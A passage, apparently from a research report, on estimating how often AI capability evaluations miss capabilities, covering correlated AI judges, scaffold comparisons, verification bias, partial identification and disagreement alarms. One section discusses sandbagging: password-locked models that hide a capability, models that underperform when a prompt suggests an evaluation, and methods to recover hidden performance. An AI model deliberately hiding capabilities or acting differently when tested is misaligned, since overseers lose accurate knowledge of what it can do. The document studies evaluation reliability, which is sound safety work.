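| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 96% |
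| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 36% |

The correction works well up to a correlation of about 0.5, but real judges often have higher correlations. On the easier of the two sets of reasoning questions, the seven models' correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings often provided little more information than one.

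On the real data, the beta-binomial intervals were wide enough to contain the true rates in most settings, but the point estimates did less well. For the most accurate judges, whose two error rates summed to less than 0.2, the estimated sum was off by 0.10 on average, more than half the true sum.

An evaluator could apply the same statistical model to repeated runs of one scaffold, since some tasks are harder than others for a given AI model. This would correct for cases that succeed only occasionally. But cases that never succeed look the same as cases without the capability, so only the assumed beta distribution would determine how many of them count as misses.

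### Do elicitation methods miss the same cases?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns grading. It applies directly when several evaluation methods rely on AI graders, because even graders from different companies will probably reject some of the same successes. Elicitation is different because scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning are ways of getting an answer out of the same model, whereas a panel of judges consists of different models reading the same answer. If the model being evaluated refuses a request, the refusal can affect all three elicitation methods.

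A few studies have run one model under several scaffolds on the same tasks. They were not designed to estimate false-negative rates, but some include enough data to calculate how much the errors overlap across scaffolds.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 with two scaffolds on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Each scaffold solved 32 tasks (82.1%), and their results differed on 12. So both solved 26 tasks, each solved 6 that the other missed, and neither solved the remaining task. If the successes are genuine, each scaffold missed either 6 of 38 tasks that the model could do (16%) or 7 of 39 (18%), depending on whether the model could do the task that neither solved. This range is narrow even without assuming that the misses are independent, because only one task is in doubt. The misses also look close to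 independent, since each scaffold solved 81% of the tasks that the other solved, about the same as its overall success rate.

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) reports very different results. It compared a single agent with a pipeline in which a manager directs a worker, so this is not purely a comparison of ways to elicit one model. Of 50 programming tasks, both set-ups solved 28, only the pipeline solved 4, only the single agent solved 1, and neither solved 17. Capture–recapture gives the single agent a false-negative rate of 4 in 32, or 13%, and implies that hardly any of the 17 unsolved tasks could have been solved. Without the independence assumption, the single agent's rate could be anywhere from 12% to 42%.

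Comparisons of more scaffolds suggest that misses tend to coincide. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on 300 programming problems. Together they solved 184, and the best one alone solved 147. The best scaffold therefore missed at least 20% of the problems that GPT-4o could solve, and the worst missed at least 45%. There were 52 problems that all five scaffolds solved. Given how many each solved, independent scaffolds would have had only about 13 to 25 in common, so some problems were easy for every scaffold and others were hard for most.

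*Harness-S* (2026) tested nine variants of a basic scaffold on 149 tasks with one small model. Each variant solved 11 to 15 tasks that the basic scaffold had failed, and together they solved 29 such tasks. Between two variants, on average, 62% of the tasks that one added were also added by the other. If each variant's added tasks had been chosen at random from the 29, the overlap would have been about 45%. These two percentages correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.3, which is within the range for AI judges.

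Part of the difference between scaffolds may be due to chance, because *Harness-S* ran each variant only once per task. A second run of the same scaffold might have solved some tasks that the first run missed. To separate chance from the effect of the scaffold, an evaluator would need to compare runs of different scaffolds with repeated runs of the same scaffold. The tasks were also ordinary ones that a model has no obvious reason to refuse or fail deliberately. Misses may coincide more often in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model might do either.

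The closest data on a dangerous capability come from *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), in which four agent scaffolds together solved 17 of 33 hacking challenges. Some challenges were solved by only one scaffold. The 16 unsolved challenges could be beyond the agents or could need a technique that none of the scaffolds used. The same uncertainty applies to a larger share of the tasks in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026), where three scaffolds all failed the same 2,170 of 2,929 tasks.

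## Can cases with a known answer replace the independence assumption?

Comparing scaffolds cannot show how many of those 2,170 unsolved tasks were within reach. But an evaluator who somehow learned the truth about 100 of them, picked at random, could estimate the number. If 15 of the 100 were within reach, about 330 of the 2,170 probably were. Epidemiologists call it partial verification when some cases get a definitive answer and the rest have only the results of imperfect tests.

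Verifying a small random sample of cases can help show whether the methods share a blind spot, which agreement between them can't establish. In the three-method example, all three methods returned negative for 5,758 of the 10,000 cases. If the methods err independently, 72 of these cases have the capability. If they share the blind spot described earlier, 884 do. An evaluator who verifies 100 of the 5,758 cases, picked at random, should find about one with the capability under independence and about 15 with the blind spot. Finding 15 would put the total missed by all three methods at about 860, with a 95% interval of roughly 500 to 1,350.

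The EM algorithm needs only a small change to use verified cases. It holds w, the probability of having the capability, at 1 or 0 for these cases in every round and fits the error rates accordingly.

Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that estimates can depend on the assumed form of dependence. *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (Albert and Dodd, 2008) developed this approach. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, they showed that verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the estimated error rates insensitive to which form is assumed.

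Their simulations gave all six tests the same sensitivity and specificity, whereas *Latent Class Analysis*, the simulation study of schistosomiasis tests, used five tests of varying accuracy. In its hardest scenario, 250 people took the tests, 8% of them were infected, and a random effect linked the tests' errors. With nobody verified, the average errors in the estimated sensitivities ranged from −0.4 to 0.2. Three models with different assumptions about dependence gave similar estimates, so agreement between them did not show that they were right. Verifying 20% of the people reduced the average error to 0.1 at most, although only about four of those 50 people would have been infected. Fitting the wrong model increased the errors far less than having no verified cases did.

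### Which cases get checked?

The verified cases have to be a random sample, or the evaluator has to choose them by a known rule that the analysis can correct for. Following up only the positives breaks this condition, but doctors often have little choice. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues) gives the example of scans that look for the spread of oesophageal cancer. A doctor can biopsy a bright spot on the scan, but without one has nowhere to take a biopsy. A failed attempt by an AI model may likewise leave nothing to inspect.

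In the first example, a method misses 120 of the 300 capable cases among 1,000. Suppose evaluators establish the truth for all 215 positives but only a random fifth of the 785 negatives.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, all checked | 180 | 35 |
| Negative, the fifth that they checked | 24 | 133 |

Counting only the checked cases would give a false-negative rate of 24/204, or 12%, when the true rate is 40%, and a specificity of 79% instead of 95%. This error is called verification bias. If no negatives were checked, the estimated false-negative rate would be zero.

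A correction by Begg and Greenes undoes the selection. The evaluators checked one negative in five, so they multiply the bottom row by five. This gives 120 misses and 665 true negatives, which restores the correct rates. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension to three screening tests, in which each combination of results can be scaled up separately.

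Some researchers plan for this from the start. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* describes a programme that screened children for rheumatic heart disease. Every child who screened positive got a confirmatory heart scan, and so did a stratified random sample of those who screened negative. The researchers then filled in the missing diagnoses 70 times, using each child's screening result, age, sex, weight and school grade.

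The correction assumes that the decision to check a case depended only on information that the researchers recorded. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test this assumption from the data. If the evaluators in the example had picked 157 negatives that looked suspicious to them, they might have found 40 hidden capabilities instead of 24. Multiplying by five would then give a false-negative rate of 53%.

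The correction is also unstable when the checked negatives include few misses. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* draws its conclusion about exactly this situation. If the evaluators could check only 20 of the 785 negatives, each miss they found would represent about 39 misses among all the negatives. They would expect to find three misses, but one or five would be unsurprising. The estimated false-negative rate would be 18% with one miss, 40% with three and 52% with five.

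In what epidemiologists call discrepancy analysis, evaluators check only the cases on which two methods disagree, since at least one method must be wrong there. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against this because the estimates are biased. In an AI evaluation, it would skip every case that both methods missed.

Using different standards to check positives and negatives can also distort estimates of a test's accuracy. de Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients who tested positive had an X-ray and most of those who tested negative got a follow-up call. But 181 of the patients who tested negative had X-rays. Reanalysing the data with X-rays as the only standard reduced the share of negative results that were correct to below the 97% needed for the test to be useful in ruling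 out fractures.

AI evaluators can hardly avoid checking successes and failures by different standards, since they can examine a success but can only retry a failure with stronger elicitation. If the stronger elicitation finds 80% of the hidden capabilities in the checked negatives, the corrected false-negative rate in the example is 35% instead of 40%. If it misses the same capabilities as the original method, the estimate could be much further off. So evaluators don't really have the random sample of verified cases that Albert and Dodd's approach needs. They can instead collect cases that they know have the capability and count how many each method misses.

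### Capabilities hidden on purpose

With known positives, an evaluator can measure how often each method misses a capability, and how often all the methods miss the same one, without assuming that their errors are independent. The evaluator has to assume instead that the known positives resemble the capable cases in the real evaluation. Known positives alone can't be used to estimate specificity or how common the capability is.

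Researchers can create cases with a known answer by building models with a hidden capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach using models that perform a task well only when the prompt contains a certain password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the model has the capability, then test whether an elicitation method can bring it out without the password.

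The researchers tried fine-tuning on five kinds of task. When a task called for a long answer, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor demonstrations left performance below its full level no matter how many the researchers used. This matters because good demonstrations may not exist for capabilities beyond those of human experts.

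The AI Security Institute's auditing exercise of December 2025 shows that estimating a miss rate requires many planted cases. The auditors could not reliably distinguish models that hid a capability from honest ones. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. Only four of the ten models were hiding a capability, so even if the auditors had caught all four, they could not have ruled out, at 95% confidence, that they would miss half of such models.

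Later methods have done better on planted capabilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, edited the internal activity of eleven password-locked models and recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance. If we count all eleven as detections, the result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%. On three models that other researchers had locked, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. Whether 44% counts as a detection depends on the threshold.

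These figures may overstate how well the method works. It needs a few examples of the model's internal activity when it is performing honestly, and for password-locked models, Le and colleagues obtained these by using the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) objects that an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation, and finds a substitute for these examples that does not require the password. A fair test of sensitivity has to exclude any help that an evaluator would not have with a natural capability.

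### Capabilities found after release

Capabilities that evaluators missed at first and someone found later are natural known positives. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is deployed. *Frontier Lag* cites a METR finding that, on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. Re-testing an old model with better elicitation can therefore reveal capabilities that the original evaluation missed. AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, which took at least 30 million tokens, is an example.

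Later discoveries show that some negative results were wrong, but only after a delay, so recent evaluations appear to miss fewer capabilities than they do. Suppose each year's models have 100 dangerous capabilities, and the evaluation always misses 40 of them. Each year, researchers discover a third of the missed capabilities that are still hidden.

| Years since release | Misses discovered so far | Apparent false-negative rate |
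|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 13 | 18% |
| 2 | 22 | 27% |
| 3 | 28 | 32% |

Someone comparing the four years of models would conclude that the evaluation had improved steadily, although its actual false-negative rate was 40% throughout. Waiting longer would help only if every hidden capability were eventually discovered. If 15 of the 40 never were, the apparent rate would level off at 29%.

The discoveries are also a selected group. People look harder at popular models and at capabilities they already suspect, and they rarely record why they didn't examine the others, so Begg and Greenes's correction doesn't apply. How a capability was discovered also affects which methods it can test well. Capabilities found by using larger token budgets, as in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, are a good test for a method with a small budget. But a method with a large budget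 would do well on them even if it missed every capability that required a better tool.

By definition, the original evaluation missed every capability that was discovered later, so its sensitivity among those capabilities is zero. To estimate its overall sensitivity, the evaluator also has to count the capabilities that the evaluation did find.

### What 20 or 30 known positives can show

Kaur calls a model known to have the capability a positive control, and reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures bring out the capability. Even a small trial would be informative. If a method finds the capability in 12 of 20 positive controls, its estimated sensitivity is 0.6, with an exact 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.81, which corresponds to a false-negative rate between 19% and 64%. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either side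 of the estimate would take about 92 positive controls.

A trial can also measure how often every method misses the same capability. Suppose an evaluator tries all the available methods on 30 known positives, and at least one method finds each of them. If the methods jointly missed a share s of such capabilities, the chance of this result would be

(1 − s)³⁰

which falls to 5% when s is 0.095. The shared miss rate is therefore below about 10% at 95% confidence. A quick approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of cases. If the methods had all missed one of the 30, the limit would be 15%, and getting it below 1% would take 299 known positives with no shared misses.

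Thirty representative cases are enough to rule out a large blind spot. In the three-method example with the blind spot, the methods jointly miss 22% of the capable cases, so the chance of no shared misses among 30 cases is about 0.06%. Without the blind spot, they jointly miss 2.4%, and the chance is 48%.

These limits assume that the 30 cases are independent, but an evaluator might plant ten capabilities in each of three models. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same model, the 30 cases would give about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the limit would rise to roughly 17%.

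### Do planted capabilities resemble natural ones?

All these figures describe planted capabilities. They apply to natural ones only if the methods miss both about equally often.

One can reasonably argue that planted capabilities are similar enough to naturally hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden when some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator does not know which. A password recreates this situation, and if someone else keeps it secret, it can stand in for a technique the evaluators haven't discovered. Le and colleagues also tested a more natural kind of hidden capability, in models that underperformed whenever a prompt suggested an evaluation, however it was worded. They recovered 95–101% of the performance there too. Evaluators may also struggle to find 30 varied natural examples, since Greenblatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "only a few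 natural elicitation failures are known".

Greenblatt and colleagues themselves list ways in which planted capabilities may differ from natural ones. A password simply turns a planted capability on or off, whereas a natural capability may depend on context in more complicated ways. Planted capabilities may also be easier to bring out, because the researchers had trained the models to be good at the task. In a toy experiment, capabilities hidden from the start of training took two to four times as much data to bring out as those hidden afterwards. Le and colleagues found that their method carried over from one dataset to others, but not from one way of hiding a capability to another. If planted capabilities differ this much among themselves, it is hard to be confident that they represent natural ones.

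Kaur adds that if the real model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a positive control that doesn't change its behaviour will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is. Passwords are also a poor stand-in for more ordinary causes of misses, such as small token budgets and broken tools. For those, an older model whose abilities are now well documented would work better as a known positive.

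Most of these differences would make planted capabilities easier to find than natural ones, so a poor result on planted capabilities is more trustworthy than a good one. A method that misses 8 of 20 easy cases probably does no better on hard ones, so its false-negative rate on natural capabilities is probably at least 40%. But finding all 30 capabilities in an easy set does little to rule out that a method consistently misses some kinds of natural capability.

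An evaluator can show how much the good result depends on the resemblance. Let u be the share of natural capabilities that are unlike anything in the planted set, and suppose the worst, that every method misses all of them. The limit on the shared miss rate then becomes

u + (1 − u) × 0.095

If u is 0.2, the limit is 28% instead of 10%. Planting more capabilities of the same kind would reduce the 0.095, but even an unlimited number would leave the limit at 20%. Planting new kinds could reduce u, but each kind needs enough cases of its own. If 30 cases are divided equally among three kinds and there are no shared misses, the limit for each kind is 26%.

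## What can be concluded without assuming independence?

Planted capabilities can measure a miss rate without assuming that methods err independently, but only if the planted capabilities resemble natural ones. An evaluator who trusts neither assumption can report every miss rate that fits the data instead of a single estimate. Economists call this partial identification, and the values that fit form the identified set. The earlier table of odds ratios was an example, but it assumed that every success was genuine. Allowing for false positives widens the range.

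### A panel with unrestricted errors

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study panels of language models that answer yes-or-no questions when nobody has recorded the right answers. They drop the independence assumption because models share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures. If the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, the panel's answers give no information about prevalence.

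The proof takes two lines. Let p be the share of cases with some pattern of results, q₁ the probability of that pattern among cases with the capability, and q₀ its probability among the rest. Then

p = πq₁ + (1 − π)q₀

where π is the prevalence. Now suppose that the results have nothing to do with the truth, so that q₁ = q₀ = p for every pattern. The right-hand side becomes πp + (1 − π)p, which equals p whatever π is. The data therefore fit a prevalence of 0, 1 or anything in between.

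Chen and colleagues consider several versions of the assumption that a sensible method returns positive more often when the capability is present, such as that capable cases get at least as many positives on average. None of these versions narrows the range, because they all allow the two groups to be equal. Requiring strictly more positives would hardly help, since the difference could be tiny. With three tests, assuming that they were better than chance settled the answer only because independence had already ruled out all but two solutions.

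A larger sample does not help either. Chen and colleagues show that a 95% confidence interval that is valid without further restrictions must span the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

The false-negative rate is just as uncertain. A method could have missed none of the capable cases, if they are exactly the ones it marked positive, or all of them, if they are all among its negatives. Here, assuming that the method is at least as good as chance does narrow the range, because its sensitivity must then be at least its overall positive rate, w, and its false-negative rate at most 1 − w. For method 1 in the three-method example, w is 0.215 and the limit is 79%, as in the last row of the blind-spot table.

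### What a minimum sensitivity and specificity add

To get a useful range, the evaluator has to say how good the methods are. Suppose a method's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b. Chen and colleagues show that the prevalence then satisfies

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ π ≤ w/a

The limits are cut off at 0 and 1 if necessary. The upper limit holds because the method marks at least a fraction a of the capable cases positive, so aπ cannot exceed w. The lower limit holds because w is highest when the method finds every capable case and raises as many false alarms as b allows, which gives a positive rate of π + (1 − π)(1 − b).

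For example, if a method marks 200 of 1,000 cases positive, then w = 0.2. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.95, the prevalence is between 0.15/0.95 ≈ 0.158 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At the lower end, the method finds all 158 capable cases and raises 42 false alarms. At the upper end, it finds 200 of the 400 capable cases and raises no false alarms.

This range requires no assumption about dependence, but it doesn't narrow the method's false-negative rate. The evaluator began by assuming that the rate was at most 50%, and every value from 0 to 50% is still possible. The minimum sensitivity, a, has to be based on separate evidence, such as a trial on known positives. In the earlier example of such a trial, the lower confidence limit of 0.36 would be a safer choice for a than the estimate of 0.6. With a = 0.36, the upper limit on prevalence rises to 56%.

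Running a method several times on each case can narrow the range. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, one model answers five versions of each question, the true prevalence is 0.65, and a and b are both 0.7. The average share of positive answers puts the prevalence between 0.38 and 0.81, and the full distribution of answers narrows this to between 0.48 and 0.78. A prevalence of 0.81 would require the other 19% of cases to have no positive answers, but only 12% of cases had none.

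### Bounding one method's misses with another

An evaluator who knows one method's error rates can use them to bound another's. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) gives the narrowest possible bounds on the second method's error rates when the two methods' errors may be related in any way.

In the three-method example, suppose the evaluator knows that method 3 has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. Its positive rate then implies that 3,000 of the 10,000 cases have the capability. Method 3 found 2,400 of these, missed 600 and returned 350 false positives. Method 1 returned positive for 1,458 of method 3's positives and 692 of its negatives.

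Method 1 found at most 1,458 + 600 = 2,058 capable cases, because only 600 of method 3's negatives have the capability. It found at least 1,458 − 350 = 1,108, which is the count if it shared all of method 3's false alarms and found none of the capable cases that method 3 missed. Method 1's false-negative rate is therefore between 31% and 63%. The table shows how this range changes with the assumptions.

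| What the evaluator assumes | Method 1's false-negative rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–100% |
| Method 1 is at least as good as chance | 0–79% |
| Method 3's specificity is 0.95 and its sensitivity is between 0.6 and 0.9 | 31–72% |
| Method 3's specificity is 0.95 and its sensitivity is 0.8 | 31–63% |
| All three methods err independently | 40% |

The third row is correct even if the methods share the blind spot described earlier. In that case, method 1's actual false-negative rate would be 54% and method 3's sensitivity would be 0.61. The last two rows would be wrong about method 3, and the last row would also be wrong about method 1.

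The range can be much narrower when the reference is good. Obradović analyses the study behind the US emergency authorisation of BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. The antigen test missed 15.4% of people who tested positive on PCR. If PCR finds 90% of infected people and never raises a false alarm, the antigen test's true false-negative rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The upper figure assumes that the antigen test missed everyone PCR missed, so it found only 0.9 × 84.6% of infected people. The lower figure is close to the upper one because few people tested positive on the antigen test but negative on PCR.

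AI evaluators have no method as well understood as PCR. Obradović acknowledges that measuring a reference's accuracy seems to require another reference, which would itself need checking against another, and so on. To end this regress, Obradović suggests using evidence such as autopsies or patients' responses to treatment. For AI evaluations, the nearest equivalent of such evidence is perhaps capabilities discovered after a model's release.

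As a compromise, Ameur and colleagues propose limiting how far the methods may depart from independence. In a simulated example with three AI judges, an agent's true success rate was 52.5%. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%, and allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. The researchers warn that evaluators cannot work out the limit from the judges' verdicts, and advise those without outside evidence for a limit to show how the estimate changes with it.

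### Why vote counts lose information

With several methods, each method's minimum error rates give a range for the prevalence, and the true prevalence must lie in all of these ranges. The evaluator can calculate them only from a record of which method returned which result.

Chen and colleagues show the difference on 1,000 responses that experts and three language models had labelled as toxic or not. The models' measured error rates serve as the minimums.

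| Model | Share it called toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 49.7–70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 39.1–73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 15.6–78.9% |

The models' combined results limit the prevalence to between 49.7% and 70.7%, a range that includes the experts' figure of 65.0%. If only the number of "toxic" votes for each response had been kept, the limits would have to come from the models' average rates, which give 34.8% to 73.1%, a range almost twice as wide. For another 28,194 responses, only the vote counts were available, and the range was 55.4% to 100%.

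A vote count doesn't show which models agreed. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were the only two models to call a response toxic in 25.0% of cases, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 were the only two to do so in 1.0%. Both cases count as two votes, although GPT-4 is far more accurate than Claude-2. In this illustration, however, knowing GPT-4's own positive rate narrowed the range, and adding the full record of agreements did not narrow it further. That record could help an evaluator who had checked how often a particular combination of models was right.

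The full record also shows what independence would have cost. Applied to the eight patterns, the exact solution for three tests gives a prevalence of 51% and these false-negative rates:

| Model | False-negative rate, expert labels | False-negative rate, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| Claude-2 | 65.5% | 57.1% |

An evaluator who trusted these estimates would think that GPT-4 missed about one toxic response in 30, when it missed one in five.

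### Alarms from disagreement

Disagreement can reveal errors even when the evaluator knows nothing about any method's accuracy. If two graders give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build alarms.

For yes-or-no answers, exactly one of two graders is wrong whenever they disagree. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on a share d of the cases and are both wrong on a share s, their error rates therefore satisfy

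e₁ + e₂ = d + 2s

Since s cannot be negative, the error rates add up to at least d, and at least one grader errs on d/2 or more of the cases. Methods 1 and 2 in the three-method example disagree on 23.6% of cases, so at least one of them is wrong on 11.8% or more. Their actual error rates are 15.5% and 16%. The disagreement does not show whether the errors are misses or false alarms. If every success is genuine, however, each disagreement is a miss, which gives the floor derived earlier.

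Corrada-Emmanuel's main example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, judged each pair as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. They agreed on 16 pairs and disagreed on 9. When they disagree, at least one grader must be wrong, and with three options both can be. They therefore made at least nine errors between them, so one of them made at least five. Measured against the majority view of human experts, they made 11 and 10 errors.

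The same counts allow both graders to be right more than half the time on each of the three options, contrary to the stronger conclusion Corrada-Emmanuel draws from them. If one grader's answers were all correct, the other would be right on 3 of the 4 pairs where the first answer was better, 10 of the 18 where the second was better, and all 3 ties. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) makes the same claim with a threshold of 46%, which this example also refutes.

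In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024), three language models checked 281 answers to arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 as incorrect and GPT-4 Turbo marked 234. These counts are enough to conclude that at least one of the two models was wrong on at least half of the incorrect answers or at least half of the correct ones. Mistral Large could have caught more than half of the incorrect answers only if there were fewer than 54 of them. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 47 answers, so it could have accepted more than half of the correct ones only if there were fewer than 94 of them, and therefore more than 187 incorrect answers. These conditions cannot both hold. In fact, both models fell short, since Mistral Large caught only 26 of the 237 incorrect answers and GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 21 of the 44 correct ones.

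These are the same inequalities that Chen and colleagues use, with a and b set to 0.5. Given limits on the error rates, the inequalities determine which prevalences are possible. If none is possible, the alarm goes off, because the methods cannot all be within those limits. The bounds give a range of prevalences but require outside evidence about accuracy. The alarm requires only a standard to test, but it does not identify which method fails the standard or by how much.

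Recording which methods agree on each case lets the alarm detect more false claims. Suppose a developer claims that methods 1 and 2 both have a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.95. Their positive rates, 0.215 and 0.28, fit this claim at any prevalence from 24% to 27%. Even at 27%, methods that good would each err on at most about 9% of cases, so they could disagree on at most 18%. They disagree on 23.6%, so the claim is false, however the methods' errors are related.

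The developer's claim may be false even if the alarm does not go off. Corrada-Emmanuel stresses that checking for logical consistency can never reveal that graders who agree are wrong, because complete agreement is compatible with any level of accuracy. In the formula above, s could have any value up to 1 − d.

An alarm can also occur when the methods are sound. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that an alarm proves only that no answer key lets all the graders meet the standard, and the test may have no valid key. For AI capabilities, this could happen if one method allowed a model 2 million tokens and another allowed 50 million. Each method could be right about what the model can do within that method's budget.

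Asking related questions can expose some errors that methods share. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models two opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same error. On three datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. The contradictions alone established lower bounds of 2% to 11% on this share.

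An evaluator could try something similar with tasks that depend on each other. If exploiting a flaw requires finding it first, and two methods both indicate that a model can exploit the flaw but cannot find it, each method has made at least one error. But if both methods return negative results for both tasks, there is no contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their claims, that when two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look the same as if both models were right.

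## How much should a negative result lower the probability that a capability is present?

If a model fails every test for a capability, the probability that it has the capability anyway depends on the tests' error rates and on how probable the capability was before testing.

In the first example, a method with sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.95 returned negative for 785 of 1,000 cases, and 120 of those had the capability. A negative result therefore lowers the probability from 0.30 to 120/785, or 0.15. In general, Bayes' theorem gives

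P(capable | negative) = π(1 − Se) / (π(1 − Se) + (1 − π)Sp)

The rule is simpler with odds, which are the probability that the capability is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

odds after = odds before × (1 − Se)/Sp

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which capable cases test negative divided by the rate at which incapable cases do. A ratio of 1 would leave the probability unchanged. Here the ratio is 0.4/0.95 = 0.42.

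If several methods err independently, you can multiply their ratios. In the three-method example, the ratios of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.21 multiply to 0.030. Three negative results therefore lower the odds that the capability is present from 0.43 to 0.0127, and the probability from 0.30 to about 0.013. This matches the earlier table, where 72 of the 5,758 cases with three negatives had the capability.

### The limit set by shared misses

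The same data also fit a prevalence of 0.4 with a quarter of the capable cases in a shared blind spot, where they look to every method like cases without the capability. For those cases, the likelihood ratio of a negative result is 1, however many methods return one. If s is the share of capable cases in the blind spot and R is the product of the ratios for the rest, then

odds after = odds before × (s + (1 − s)R)

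With s = 0.25 and R = 0.030, the odds fall from 0.67 to 0.18, and the probability falls from 0.40 to about 0.15.

| Methods that returned negative | Probability, independent errors | Probability, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Method 1 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Methods 1 and 2 | 0.057 | 0.19 |
| All three | 0.013 | 0.154 |
| All three and three more just like them | 0.0004 | 0.143 |
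| Any number | approaches 0 | never below 0.143 |

Adding methods with the same blind spot can shrink R but not s, so the odds can never fall below the original odds times s. Here that limit is odds of 1/6, or a probability of 1/7, and three methods have almost reached it.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, describe the same limit in cryptography. Software checks whether a large number is prime by running a test that wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After k rounds, the chance of a wrong acceptance should be at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a memory error can flip a single bit of the program and make it accept everything. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at p = 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a machine that restarts once a month, so the true rate is

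4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p

After 21 rounds, the memory error is already the larger risk, and further rounds barely help.

Engineers who build backup systems call such events common-cause failures. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes them as a dominant reason redundant systems fail. The usual measure is the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines as the share of a component's failures that come from events disabling the whole group. Suppose each of six evaluation methods misses 30% of capabilities and the beta factor is 0.1. Then all six miss the same capability at least 3% of the time, compared with 0.07% if their misses were independent.

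Unanimous results can even reduce confidence. In another example from Gunn and colleagues, witnesses at a police line-up pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in a hundred is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to 94%, but ten raise it to only 59%, because so much agreement suggests a biased line-up.

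An AI evaluation could have a similar problem if a broken tool made the model fail every task. Evaluators can check for this by including easy tasks that the model should pass. If it fails those too, its failures on the hard tasks are weak evidence about its abilities.

### What is a clean benchmark result worth?

Kaur works out how much evidence a clean result provides, meaning a test in which no prompt produced a harmful output. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the model produces harm at an elevated rate pᵤ, or at an acceptable rate pₛ. For n independent prompts, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

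((1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, a negative result on all 520 is 0.77 times as likely under the elevated rate as under the acceptable one. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to 44%. Kaur also expresses this as 0.375 bits of evidence, where one bit halves or doubles the odds.

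The same clean result is much more informative about common harms. The table keeps the acceptable rate at half the elevated one.

| Elevated harm rate | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

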